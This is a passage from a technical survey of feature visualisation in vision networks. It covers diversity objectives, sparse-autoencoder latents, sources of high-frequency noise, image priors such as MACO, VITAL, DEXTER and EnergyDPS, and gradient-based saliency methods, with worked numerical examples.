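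Running the search from more random starts does not reliably uncover this variety. Cadena and colleagues explain why with a model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and angle, almost regardless of where the dark and light bands fall. In their model the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the bands, but one position excites the cell slightly more than the rest. Four of six searches ended at that position. Someone looking at the results would probably conclude that the cell responds only to stripes in that position.

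The nine starts in the 2009 experiments converged, which is evidence that the response had one highest point, but not that it fell off steeply around that point. A unit can have one peak and still respond nearly as strongly to a wide range of other images.

A more direct approach is to compute several images together and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* measures similarity with a Gram matrix, a table that records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

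$$G_{cd} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ijc}\,a_{ijd} , \qquad C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_p)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_q)\rVert} .$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are two of the computed images, and "vec" turns a table into a single list. The search maximises the diversity term $C$ along with the unit's activation. Because the Gram matrix sums over positions, two images with the same textures in different arrangements still count as similar.

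For one unit in Inception V1, a search without the diversity term produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the term, all the images had fur, but one had upward curves and several had no eyes. The photographs that most activated the unit broadly supported the idea that it responds to fur texture, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, because the diversity term pushes images to differ, it may add irrelevant details, including eyes. It also doesn't separate varieties as a person would, for example by putting footballs in one image and tennis balls in another.

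Cadena and colleagues instead maximise

$$\sum_i h(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i,j} d(x_i, x_j) ,$$

where $P$ is a model of how likely an image is and $d$ is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer. They use the smallest distance between any two images because the average is easy to exploit. For the complex cell, half the images could show one position of the stripes and half the opposite position, which would make the average distance large while producing only two distinct pictures. They increase $\lambda$ until the average activation is about to fall below a threshold. With a suitable value, the six images for the complex cell spread evenly over the possible positions.

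They then examined 256 units in an early-to-middle layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with the threshold at 90% of the maximum activation. The smallest distance between images was 2 to 100 times as large as in ordinary searches from random starts. Images for units in a network with random weights could vary much less, so training must have produced most of the variety. Some trained units stayed active when the position and angle of a texture changed, while others responded only to a shape in a particular place, though its colour and size could vary.

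Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, took the variety from real photographs. For an output such as "bell pepper", their program

1. runs all of the roughly 1,300 training images of that class through the network and records 4,096 activations for each from a late layer;
2. compresses these records to two dimensions, so that similar images lie close together;
3. divides the resulting map into ten clusters;
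4. averages the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster; and
5. starts activation maximisation from each average instead of from random noise.

The bell-pepper images included a single red pepper, a group of yellow ones and green peppers on the plant. The program produced shop fronts and rows of fruit for "grocery store". The network classified two of the fruit images as "custard apple" and "fig" ahead of "grocery store", although the search had maximised only the output for that class.

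These pictures are more natural and easier to read than a mixture of all the varieties, but the starting images complicate the interpretation. An average of 15 photographs of green peppers already contains green and a rough outline, so some of the final picture may come from the photographs. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so asking for ten gives ten pictures however many varieties the unit distinguishes. *Feature Visualization* says the method has had limited success.

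### From units to sparse-autoencoder latents

Diverse pictures can reveal that a unit is polysemantic, but they do not separate its meanings. Researchers now often try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. It approximates a vector of activations $a$ as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i ,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i(a)$, its *latent*, says how much of that direction is present. A penalty keeps most latents at or near zero for any given input. There are often more latents than units, so a unit that responds to cats and cars might contribute to one latent for each. Activation maximisation needs almost no change: the program runs the image through the network and then the encoder, and maximises a latent.

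Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of Inception V1, with two to eight times as many latents as inputs, and compared pictures of latents with pictures of the most closely related units. In one layer, a latent responded fairly cleanly to gradients of brightness. Earlier attempts to classify the unit most involved in this latent had failed. The autoencoder broke that unit down into latents for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complex patterns. Other latents responded to curves at angles for which the network had no dedicated unit. Gorton confirmed these responses with drawings of curves, so this result does not depend on interpreting the pictures of latents.

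The separation was incomplete in at least one case. For a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles, the autoencoder produced two latents that each responded to one of the curves and a third that still responded to both. The third grew weaker as Gorton strengthened the sparsity penalty, which suggests that the autoencoder had failed to split it, but also that the choice of penalty affects which features appear. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count.

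Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, maximised latents from a much later point in ResNet-18, after adapting the network to ten ImageNet classes. The image for the latent most associated with golf balls started as noise, developed circles and ended as dimpled balls. The encoder has no nonlinearity, so each latent is a weighted sum of 512 numbers from the network plus a constant. Maximising a latent is therefore the direction objective from the table, with weights learned by the autoencoder. Since the golf-ball latent largely tracks one class, its image shows little that maximising the class logit could not have shown. Flovik also describes latents that several classes share, such as one for tower-like structures in churches and old petrol pumps, and illustrates that one with photographs.

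Latents can also be studied without computing images. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) interprets a vision model's latents from the images that activate them most, and found one that responds mostly to gulls and another that responds to the heads and throats of animals from several classes. As with any dataset search, this evidence is limited because the images may share more than one property. *ADAPT* (2026) applies feature visualisation to language models by searching for text that strongly activates a latent. Text consists of separate tokens, which cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the search needs methods designed for prompts.

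### High-frequency noise

An unconstrained search usually fails on a modern convolutional network, whatever the target. *Feature Visualization* reports that the image fills with high-frequency patterns, in which values change abruptly from one pixel to the next, and that careful tuning of the step size does not help. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the noise dominates. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the network confidently labels an image "bell pepper" when a person sees only coloured static.

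Gradient ascent tends to produce static rather than pen strokes, partly because many tiny changes add up. A unit might be connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with weights of +0.1 and −0.1 in an irregular pattern. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by 0.05 increases the weighted sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. A solid pen stroke would cover both positive and negative weights, so much of its effect would cancel. Gradient ascent adjusts each pixel according to that pixel's own slope, so its changes follow the irregular pattern of the weights.

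The same arithmetic is behind adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. A search that maximises "ostrich" can start from a photograph of a school bus and change the label while the picture still looks like a bus. It can also start from noise and get the label without producing anything that looks like an ostrich. Zhu and Cangelosi add that natural images consist mainly of smooth, low-frequency content. The patterns are therefore far from anything in the training data, and training has done little to correct the network's response to them.

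Strides and pooling also add noise, because they pass the gradient back unevenly. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates this with a 2×2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1, and moves across a 16×16 image in steps of two pixels. The windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at one pixel in each 2×2 block and 1 at the other three, whatever the image contains. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case, found in common ResNet models, in which a 1×1 filter with a stride of two reads only a quarter of its inputs, so the rest receive no gradient through it.

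Max pooling has a similar effect. In the example network, each first-layer channel has 576 values and pooling keeps 144, so at most a quarter of them can pass a gradient back at any step. Average pooling would divide the gradient equally among the four values in each block. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in ResNet-50 while studying attribution maps, which rely on the same gradients. High-frequency content rose sharply at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained copy of the network, and replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced it. This part of the noise therefore comes from the architecture rather than from training.

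Erhan and colleagues obtained readable MNIST patterns with a fixed norm as the only constraint. Their networks had no strides or pooling, and had learned to model digits rather than only to classify them. Either fact might explain the cleaner images, but their experiments do not separate the two.

Searches that use no gradient can fail in the same way, so a cleaner gradient would not be enough. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images for a LeNet with an error rate of only 0.94% on MNIST's test digits. Their program changed pixels at random and kept whichever images raised the network's confidence in a digit. Within 50 generations it had produced, for every digit, images that looked like static but were labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Another version of the program built images from regular shapes. These were also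 unrecognisable, but the ones for 1 tended to contain vertical bars and the ones for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half, so they preserved some of what the network uses to identify a digit. When the researchers retrained the network to put such images in a separate class, further evolution produced new ones that fooled it. To produce a picture that a person can interpret, the search needs an image prior, which is a rule or model that pushes the image towards looking like real ones.

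## Penalties, Fourier methods and learned image priors

Every method of reducing high-frequency noise adds something to the image that did not come from the network being visualised. *Feature Visualization* orders these methods by how much they add. The weakest discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or require the image to keep exciting the unit after a small shift. The strongest search only among images that a second model, trained on photographs, can generate. Stronger methods give more readable images but make it harder to tell whether a detail came from the network or from the method.

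### Penalties on the pixels

A penalty changes the objective of the search to

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; h(x) - \lambda R(x) ,$$

where the penalty $R(x)$, weighted by $\lambda$, is large for unnatural images. Two common choices are the L2 penalty and total variation:

$$R_{2}(x) = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}^2 , \qquad R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{ij})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{ij})^2} .$$

The L2 penalty, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their class images, keeps pixel values small. Total variation measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours below and to the right. For a single row of pixels, it is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours.

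Take a unit that adds up four pixels with equal weights. It responds with 2 to each of these rows:

| Row of pixels | L2 penalty | Total variation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) | 1.56 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The response alone gives no basis for choosing among the rows, and the L2 penalty does not separate the first two. Total variation separates them, giving an objective of 0.5 for the alternating row and 1.5 for the row with a single edge when $\lambda$ is 0.5. Both penalties are lowest for the flat grey row, so a large $\lambda$ produces a nearly blank image.

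Total variation is the same for a sharp edge as for a gradual ramp, so penalising it does not blur outlines. But it is awkward to optimise because its derivative is undefined wherever the image is flat, as Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*. Programs therefore add a small constant or use a special algorithm.

### Blurring the image or the gradient

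Blurring needs no extra term in the objective. A simple blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Inside a long row of alternating 0s and 1s, every pixel becomes ½ and the pattern disappears in one step. The edge in (0, 0, 1, 1) remains but softens to (0, ¼, ¾, 1).

Baust and colleagues show that blurring the image after every step is equivalent to penalising squared differences. In the last column of the table, which shows this penalty, the penalty for a sharp edge is three times that for a ramp. This explains the problem described in *Feature Visualization*, that blurring discourages real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, preserves edges better.

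The program can instead blur only the gradient and add the result to an unblurred image. Fine patterns can then still build up if the gradient adds to them at every step. Suppose that one blur halves a fine pattern and weakens a broad one by 1%, and that the gradient, before any blurring, adds 1 to the strength of each pattern at every step. If the program blurs the whole image each time, the fine pattern never exceeds a strength of 1, while the broad one reaches 63 after 100 steps. If it blurs only the gradient, the fine pattern reaches 50 after 100 steps and the broad one reaches 99.

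Baust and colleagues compared the two schemes on the "king crab" output of VGG-19. Blurring only the gradient produced mostly fine detail. Blurring the image produced both coarse and fine structure, and the pictures with coarse structure also showed people in the background holding the crab, as in some ImageNet photographs. The pictures made by blurring only the gradient did not show that the network associates king crabs with people.

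### Jitter, rotation and scaling

Another approach is to require that the picture still excite the unit after a small random change:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[h(\tau(x))\big] ,$$

where $\tau$ is a random shift (called jitter), rotation or change of scale, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over such changes. In practice the program draws one random transformation at each step and computes the gradient through it, so the averaging happens over the course of the search.

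Jitter works because fine patterns depend on exact alignment. A unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) responds with 2 to the row (1, 0, 1, 0). Shifting the pattern by one pixel changes the response to −2, so the average over the two positions is zero. A unit with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) responds with 2 to an aligned edge and with 1 if the edge moves by one pixel. Jitter therefore removes the reward for the alternating pattern but keeps most of the reward for the edge.

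For its own pictures, *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. It reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a method that suppresses high frequencies.

### Gradient ascent in Fourier space

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the frame once to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. *Feature Visualization* optimises the coefficients of these waves instead of the pixels. The image is

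$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z) ,$$

where $z$ holds the adjustable coefficients, $w$ is a fixed set of weights that are larger for broad waves, $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels.

This changes the path of the ascent but not the maxima. The conversion is linear and reversible, so it can be written as $x = Az$ with an invertible matrix $A$. A gradient step on $z$ then changes the image by

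$$\Delta x = \eta\, A A^{\top} \nabla h(x) .$$

The step is zero only where the ordinary gradient is zero, and any other step increases the objective if it is small enough. The maxima are the same images as before, but each wave's amplitude now changes at a rate proportional to the square of its weight. For the same slope, a fine wave with a weight of 0.1 changes a hundred times more slowly than a broad wave with a weight of 1.

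The slower speed matters because searches stop long before they reach a maximum. It also matters if there are several local maxima, because the path determines which one the search approaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell how much of the improvement came from each effect. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the searches had not finished. Fourier optimisation reduced high-frequency patterns even when they switched off every other constraint.

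Colour needs separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training set and optimises uncorrelated combinations of the three channels, which also changes only the path the optimisation takes.

### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

These methods were enough for Inception V1 but not for many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues averaged the spectra of Fourier-optimised class images from a vision transformer and found much more high-frequency energy than in ImageNet photographs. Adding more transformations did not solve the problem.

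Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[h(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})))\big] , \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)| .$$

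The inputs are the network and $r$, the average magnitude of each wave in a set of photographs $D$, usually ImageNet. The output is an image with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the average photograph. Fixing the magnitudes rules out most images, whereas the previous method changes the path of the optimisation. The constraint is a stricter form of the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. The sum of squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes, so fixing every magnitude fixes each frequency's contribution to the norm as well as the norm itself.

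MACO needs only two transformations, random crops and a little added noise. Removing them on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images much less like photographs and harder for a person to interpret.

Tests of MACO have given conflicting results. Fel and colleagues made class images from a ResNet and showed them to six other classifiers, which gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the MACO images, compared with 20% to 64% of ordinary Fourier images. But when Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran MACO on a ResNet-50 in *VITAL*, the same network gave the intended label to only 29% of the images, and to 2% at a higher resolution. The two teams used different versions of ResNet, image sizes and optimisers, so neither result shows how well MACO works in general.

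Results also depend on the target being visualised. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to draw the six units that contributed most to a prediction, then had the same network classify the drawing. ResNet-50 repeated its original prediction in 92% of cases, but a vision transformer did so in 11%. The transformer repeated its prediction in 99% of cases when they drew sparse-autoencoder latents instead of its own units.

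Fel and colleagues also tested whether people could use the pictures. Their 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and guessed which copy excited a class output more. The odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO pictures as with no pictures. Ordinary Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no pictures. All the targets were outputs for named classes such as "broccoli" and "hot dog", so the study gives little evidence about units inside the network, whose features may have no name.

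### Generator networks

A fixed spectrum controls the balance of detail but not what the image depicts. A generator network controls much more. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator $G$ that had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Their program searches for the code

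$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert ,$$

and the output is the image $G(\hat{y})$. The gradient runs from the chosen unit back through the image and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The program also keeps each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs.

The results looked almost like photographs, partly because the researchers tried many settings at random and kept those that gave the best images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a neuron and how recognisable it was.

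Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of such a picture comes from the generator by training three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled for the first network, their colour channels swapped for the second and heavy blurring for the third. With the same generator throughout, pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often had natural structure and colours. This is good evidence that the layout, colour and sharpness of the pictures depend on the network. The evidence does not cover details that barely affect the unit's response, because the generator can fill those in freely.

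In a second test, they asked why the pictures for some classes, such as "school bus", rarely showed the whole object. Only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed a bus in a standard view. After they moved those photographs into a separate class and retrained the network, the pictures for the new class showed entire buses, so the partial views had come from the training data rather than from a weakness of the generator.

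Comparisons between networks are less reliable. The same generator produced its best pictures for CaffeNet, worse ones for Inception V1 and the worst for ResNet-50. The researchers suggested that the generator suits networks that resemble CaffeNet, or that gradients pass less well through deeper networks. If either explanation is right, a poor picture would not mean that ResNet-50 had learned poorer features.

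### VITAL: matching the features of real images

VITAL adjusts the pixels of a new image until the channels in several layers have roughly the same distribution of activations as they do for a set of reference images, usually 50. It does not search for the strongest response. For a class, the reference images are random training photographs, and for a unit inside the network, they are the patches that activate it most.

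The program compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose that a channel has four positions, with activations (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6) for the new image, and that the sorted activations of the reference images average (0, 0, 0.3, 1). The program pairs the values by rank, which gives the new image a target of (0, 1, 0, 0.3). The loss is the mean squared difference between the activations and the target, here 0.0375. The full objective sums these losses over channels and layers and adds small total-variation and L2 penalties.

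Within a channel, this loss depends on the number of strong responses but not on their positions. A picture covered in eyes would have too many strong responses in an eye-detecting channel, so VITAL avoids the repeated patterns common in other methods. The lack of position information may also explain some of VITAL's failures, such as an ambulance with jumbled parts.

When VITAL visualises a class, its basic loss includes neither the class output nor its weights. The picture therefore shows which features photographs of the class produce inside the network, whether or not the class output uses them. For an inner unit, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an attribution method's estimate of how much that activation affects the unit. Without this weighting, a picture for a unit that detects beaks might include grass because birds often stand on it. When Görgün and colleagues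 tried the same weighting on the mushroom class "agaric", the picture concentrated on the cap and was less complete than the unweighted one. They describe this as a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and what the network uses.

The table gives their results for class images from ResNet-50. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with captions. FID measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of photographs. DeepInversion is an older method that also matches feature statistics.

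| Images | Intended label from ResNet-50 | Intended label from CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier optimisation | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

FID is close to what VITAL optimises, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP was not used to make the images, so its accuracy is a fairer measure of how recognisable they are. But a recognisable image is not necessarily faithful. When the researchers added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% to 47%, while ResNet-50 still gave the intended label to 99.9% of the generated images. The appearance of the generated images therefore depends heavily on the reference images, and one cannot tell from the network's own labels when the reference images are wrong.

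A test on 90 inner units is more informative because it uses the units' own responses. Each comparison was between a generated image and one of the 50 photographs that most excited the unit. VITAL's images excited the unit more than the photograph did in about 56% of comparisons, and MACO's did in 26%. VITAL's images were therefore about as exciting as the best real ones, although VITAL had not maximised the response.

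Görgün and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, 58 people rated how well class images matched a word and how well images for inner units matched the patches that excite them most, and VITAL received the highest ratings. The second rating favours VITAL because VITAL uses such patches as its references. The most convincing part is that participants also described class images in their own words without knowing the class. The median similarity between description and class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, on a scale where 1 means identical.

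The second study had 42 participants and used the same kind of task as the MACO study, with partly covered photographs. For inner units, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL (120 of 126 answers), 89% with MACO (112) and 87% with ordinary Fourier images (110). The difference between VITAL and MACO is only eight answers. The study reports no results for people working without pictures. In a pilot for the MACO study, people without pictures were right 83% of the time until Fel and colleagues made the task harder, so people might have got much of the 95% right without them.

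### DEXTER: from words to images

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, rely on two large models that already exist. BERT is a language model that fills in missing words, and Stable Diffusion draws images from text. The only other input is the classifier under study. The method works as follows:

1. A list of adjustable vectors influences BERT as it fills the gaps in a sentence.
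2. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence.
3. The classifier processes the image, and the program back-propagates from the chosen output or unit, through the image and the text, to the adjustable vectors.

Only those vectors change. The outputs are the words, a set of images and a report that a language model compiles from captions of the images.

Words cannot change gradually, so DEXTER uses a standard approximation that lets a gradient through. The gradient that reached the vectors was still too weak, so the researchers added a second loss that favours words that worked well earlier in the search. This loss raised the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class from about 12% to about 75%.

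Comparing DEXTER's optimised words with the class name alone indicates how much the classifier contributes to the images. Carnemolla and colleagues used 30 ImageNet classes. For half of them they studied features that belong to the object, and for the other half spurious features, such as a typical background. In the first group, Stable Diffusion produced images of the target class 86% of the time from the class name alone and 88% from the optimised words. In the second group, the figures were 43% and 63%. Stable Diffusion therefore needs almost no help from the classifier to draw a convincing example of an ordinary object, and the example reveals little about the classifier. The optimised words are more informative when they include something unexpected. For "dog sled", the five most active features in one network were all spurious, and none of them included a sled.

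In one study, 100 participants compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps of the regions that had excited the classifier. DiffExplainer is an earlier method that optimises a prompt made of continuous vectors rather than words. Participants more often saw a similarity of meaning or context with DEXTER, and a similarity of shape, texture or colour with DiffExplainer. One would expect this if a prompt of ordinary words conveys the kind of object better than its exact appearance.

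### The KL-minimal account

Is a mild penalty at least free of such problems? Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, argued that it is not, because any regularisation is a "pre-interpretation" that expresses a unit in terms of natural images before anyone has looked at the result. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this idea a mathematical form. The image that maximises $h(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is also the most probable image under the distribution

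$$\pi(x) \propto e^{h(x)}\, e^{-\lambda R(x)} .$$

The second factor is an implicit prior. With a total variation penalty and $\lambda = 1$, it makes the row (0, 0, 1, 1) about seven times as probable as (0, 1, 0, 1), whatever the network computes.

The most probable image can also be very unusual. If each of 784 pixels is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable image is entirely zero, but nearly all samples have a norm close to 28. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe a unit by a whole distribution of images, $q$. They choose the one that stays closest to the distribution of natural images, $p$, while reaching an average activation of at least $m$:

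$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[s(x)] \geq m .$$

Here $s(x)$ is the activation, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)} ,$$

where $\beta$ depends on $m$. Suppose that 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. If $e^{\beta}$ is 10, the formula changes these shares to about 32%, 32% and 36%, and the average activation rises from 0.11 to 1.04. Strongly activating images become common, but the weaker ones remain in view. A search for the maximum would show only the last group.

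The researchers' program, EnergyDPS, draws samples from $q$ with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of $s$ and moves the sample slightly in the direction that increases $s$. Its inputs are the diffusion model and the unit or latent under study. It produces a varied set of images rather than optimising a single one.

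On this account, methods such as DiffExplainer and DEXTER are limited because they can reach only distributions that some prompt describes, and many features inside a network have no good description in words. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, the best prompt can never give a distribution closer to natural images than $q$, and that the shortfall is at least as large as the divergence between its distribution and $q$. They also criticise adding another goal, such as matching a text or class. When they increased the match with a fixed text prompt while keeping a latent's activation nearly constant, the pictures changed completely and so reflected the text more than the latent.

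The main experiment compared methods on 100 latents from DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. Four people and two language models rated sets of four images without being told which method had made them. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly a set conveyed a shared meaning, the people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. However, DiffExplainer's images activated the latents almost as strongly as those of EnergyDPS. The experiment therefore supports the claim that optimised prompts produce less readable images of inner features, but not the stronger claim that these images fail to activate the features. DEXTER was not tested, but the criticism should apply to it more strongly because its prompts consist of ordinary words, which are more restrictive than DiffExplainer's vectors.

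EnergyDPS also has a strong prior. Zhou and colleagues concede that a model of natural images may hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. For example, a network may confidently label static as a digit, but a diffusion model trained on photographs would be unlikely to generate static.

### Adapting the priors to grey digits

Several of these methods make assumptions that hold for photographs but not for MNIST images. The table lists the likely consequences for the example network, inferred from how the methods work rather than from experiments.

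| Method | Assumption | Likely effect on digits |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Values near zero are normal | Reasonable if zero means blank paper, though it favours thin or faint strokes |
| Total variation | Outlines are short | Suits the blank background, but may fill in the loops of an 8 |
| Shifts of up to 16 pixels | Position hardly matters | Pushes much of a 20-pixel digit out of the frame; one or two pixels would be safer |
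| Colour decorrelation | There are three correlated colour channels | None, because digits have one channel |
| MACO with ImageNet magnitudes | The image has the spectrum of an average photograph | The wrong balance of coarse and fine detail |
| Generator or diffusion model trained on photographs | The image resembles a photograph | Few or no plausible 28×28 digits |

MACO may be unnecessary for the example network, a small LeNet, because Fel and colleagues did not see the excess of high frequencies in LeNet. The static that fooled a LeNet in 2014 came from a search with no control over frequencies, so the two findings are compatible. Replacing the ImageNet magnitudes with an average over MNIST would correct the balance of detail, but it would also require a picture of a 1 to contain as much ink as a picture of an 8, because the magnitude at zero frequency is the sum of all the pixels.

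VITAL should be easier to adapt, because it takes its statistics from reference images that the researcher supplies. Görgün and colleagues applied it successfully to CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. For MNIST, the reference images would be digits.

A generator trained on MNIST would produce convincing digits, which may mislead a researcher about what a neuron responds to. In a picture of a single neuron in the second convolutional layer, everything outside the 14×14 receptive field comes from the generator alone. A researcher can crop this away, but the generator also influences the pixels inside the receptive field, where its effect can't be separated from the neuron's by cropping.

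## Methods that start from a given image

Attribution and inversion need a particular image, while activation maximisation needs only a network and a choice of unit. Pictures produced by attribution and inversion often appear beside feature visualisations and can look much like them.

### Gradient saliency maps

In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximated it by a linear function near the given image $I_0$ and used the weights of that function:

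$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b , \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0} , \qquad M_{ij} = |w_{ij}| .$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $M$ is the saliency map. For a colour photograph, the map takes the largest of the three values at each pixel. One backward pass gives the whole map.

A small change to a bright pixel in this map would alter the score a lot, but the pixel itself may have contributed nothing to the score. For example, if the score is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the image has the pixels (0, 1), the whole score comes from the second pixel, but the map is twice as bright at the first. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives (0, 1), which adds up to the score. On MNIST, however, this variant, called *gradient × input*, is zero at every background pixel, so the map always has the shape of the digit, whatever the network has learned.

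The gradient can also be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where *x* is the pixel's value. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel is responsible for the entire output. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, usually a blank image, to the given image, and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel. With a baseline of 0, the average is ½ and the change is 2, which gives the correct contribution of 1.

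Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and used a segmentation program to find the rest of the object. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on class labels, not object locations. The maps must therefore fall on the right object fairly often, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

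### Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, of Zeiler and Fergus runs a trained network's steps in reverse. It is the method that revealed the grass detector described earlier. To picture one activation, the program runs the image forward, sets all other activations in that layer to zero, and repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

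1. *Unpool.* During the forward pass, the program recorded a "switch" for each pooling block, which is the position of the largest value. It now puts the returning value at that position and zeros elsewhere. If a block held 1, 7, 3 and 2 and the returning value is 5, the block becomes 0, 5, 0 and 0.
2. *Rectify.* It replaces negative values with zero.
3. *Filter.* It applies the layer's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, which sends each value back to the positions it came from.

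The switches come from one image, so the result looks like a fragment of that image. It shows what activated the channel in that image, so a researcher needs many fragments to judge what the channel responds to in general.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the first and third steps are the same as in ordinary back-propagation, so the deconvnet differs from a gradient only at ReLU. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*, which combines the two methods' ReLU rules. The table shows what each method passes back through three ReLU neurons with forward inputs (2, −1, 3) when the signal from the layer above is (−1, 4, 5).

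| Method | Keeps the signal where | Signal passed back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the forward input was positive | (−1, 0, 5) |
| Deconvnet | the signal itself is positive | (0, 4, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 5) |

Only the first row is a true derivative. The deconvnet passes the 4 back through an inactive neuron, where a small change could not have affected the response. Guided backpropagation blocks the 4 but also discards the −1, which came from a neuron that was lowering the response, so its map leaves out evidence against the class.

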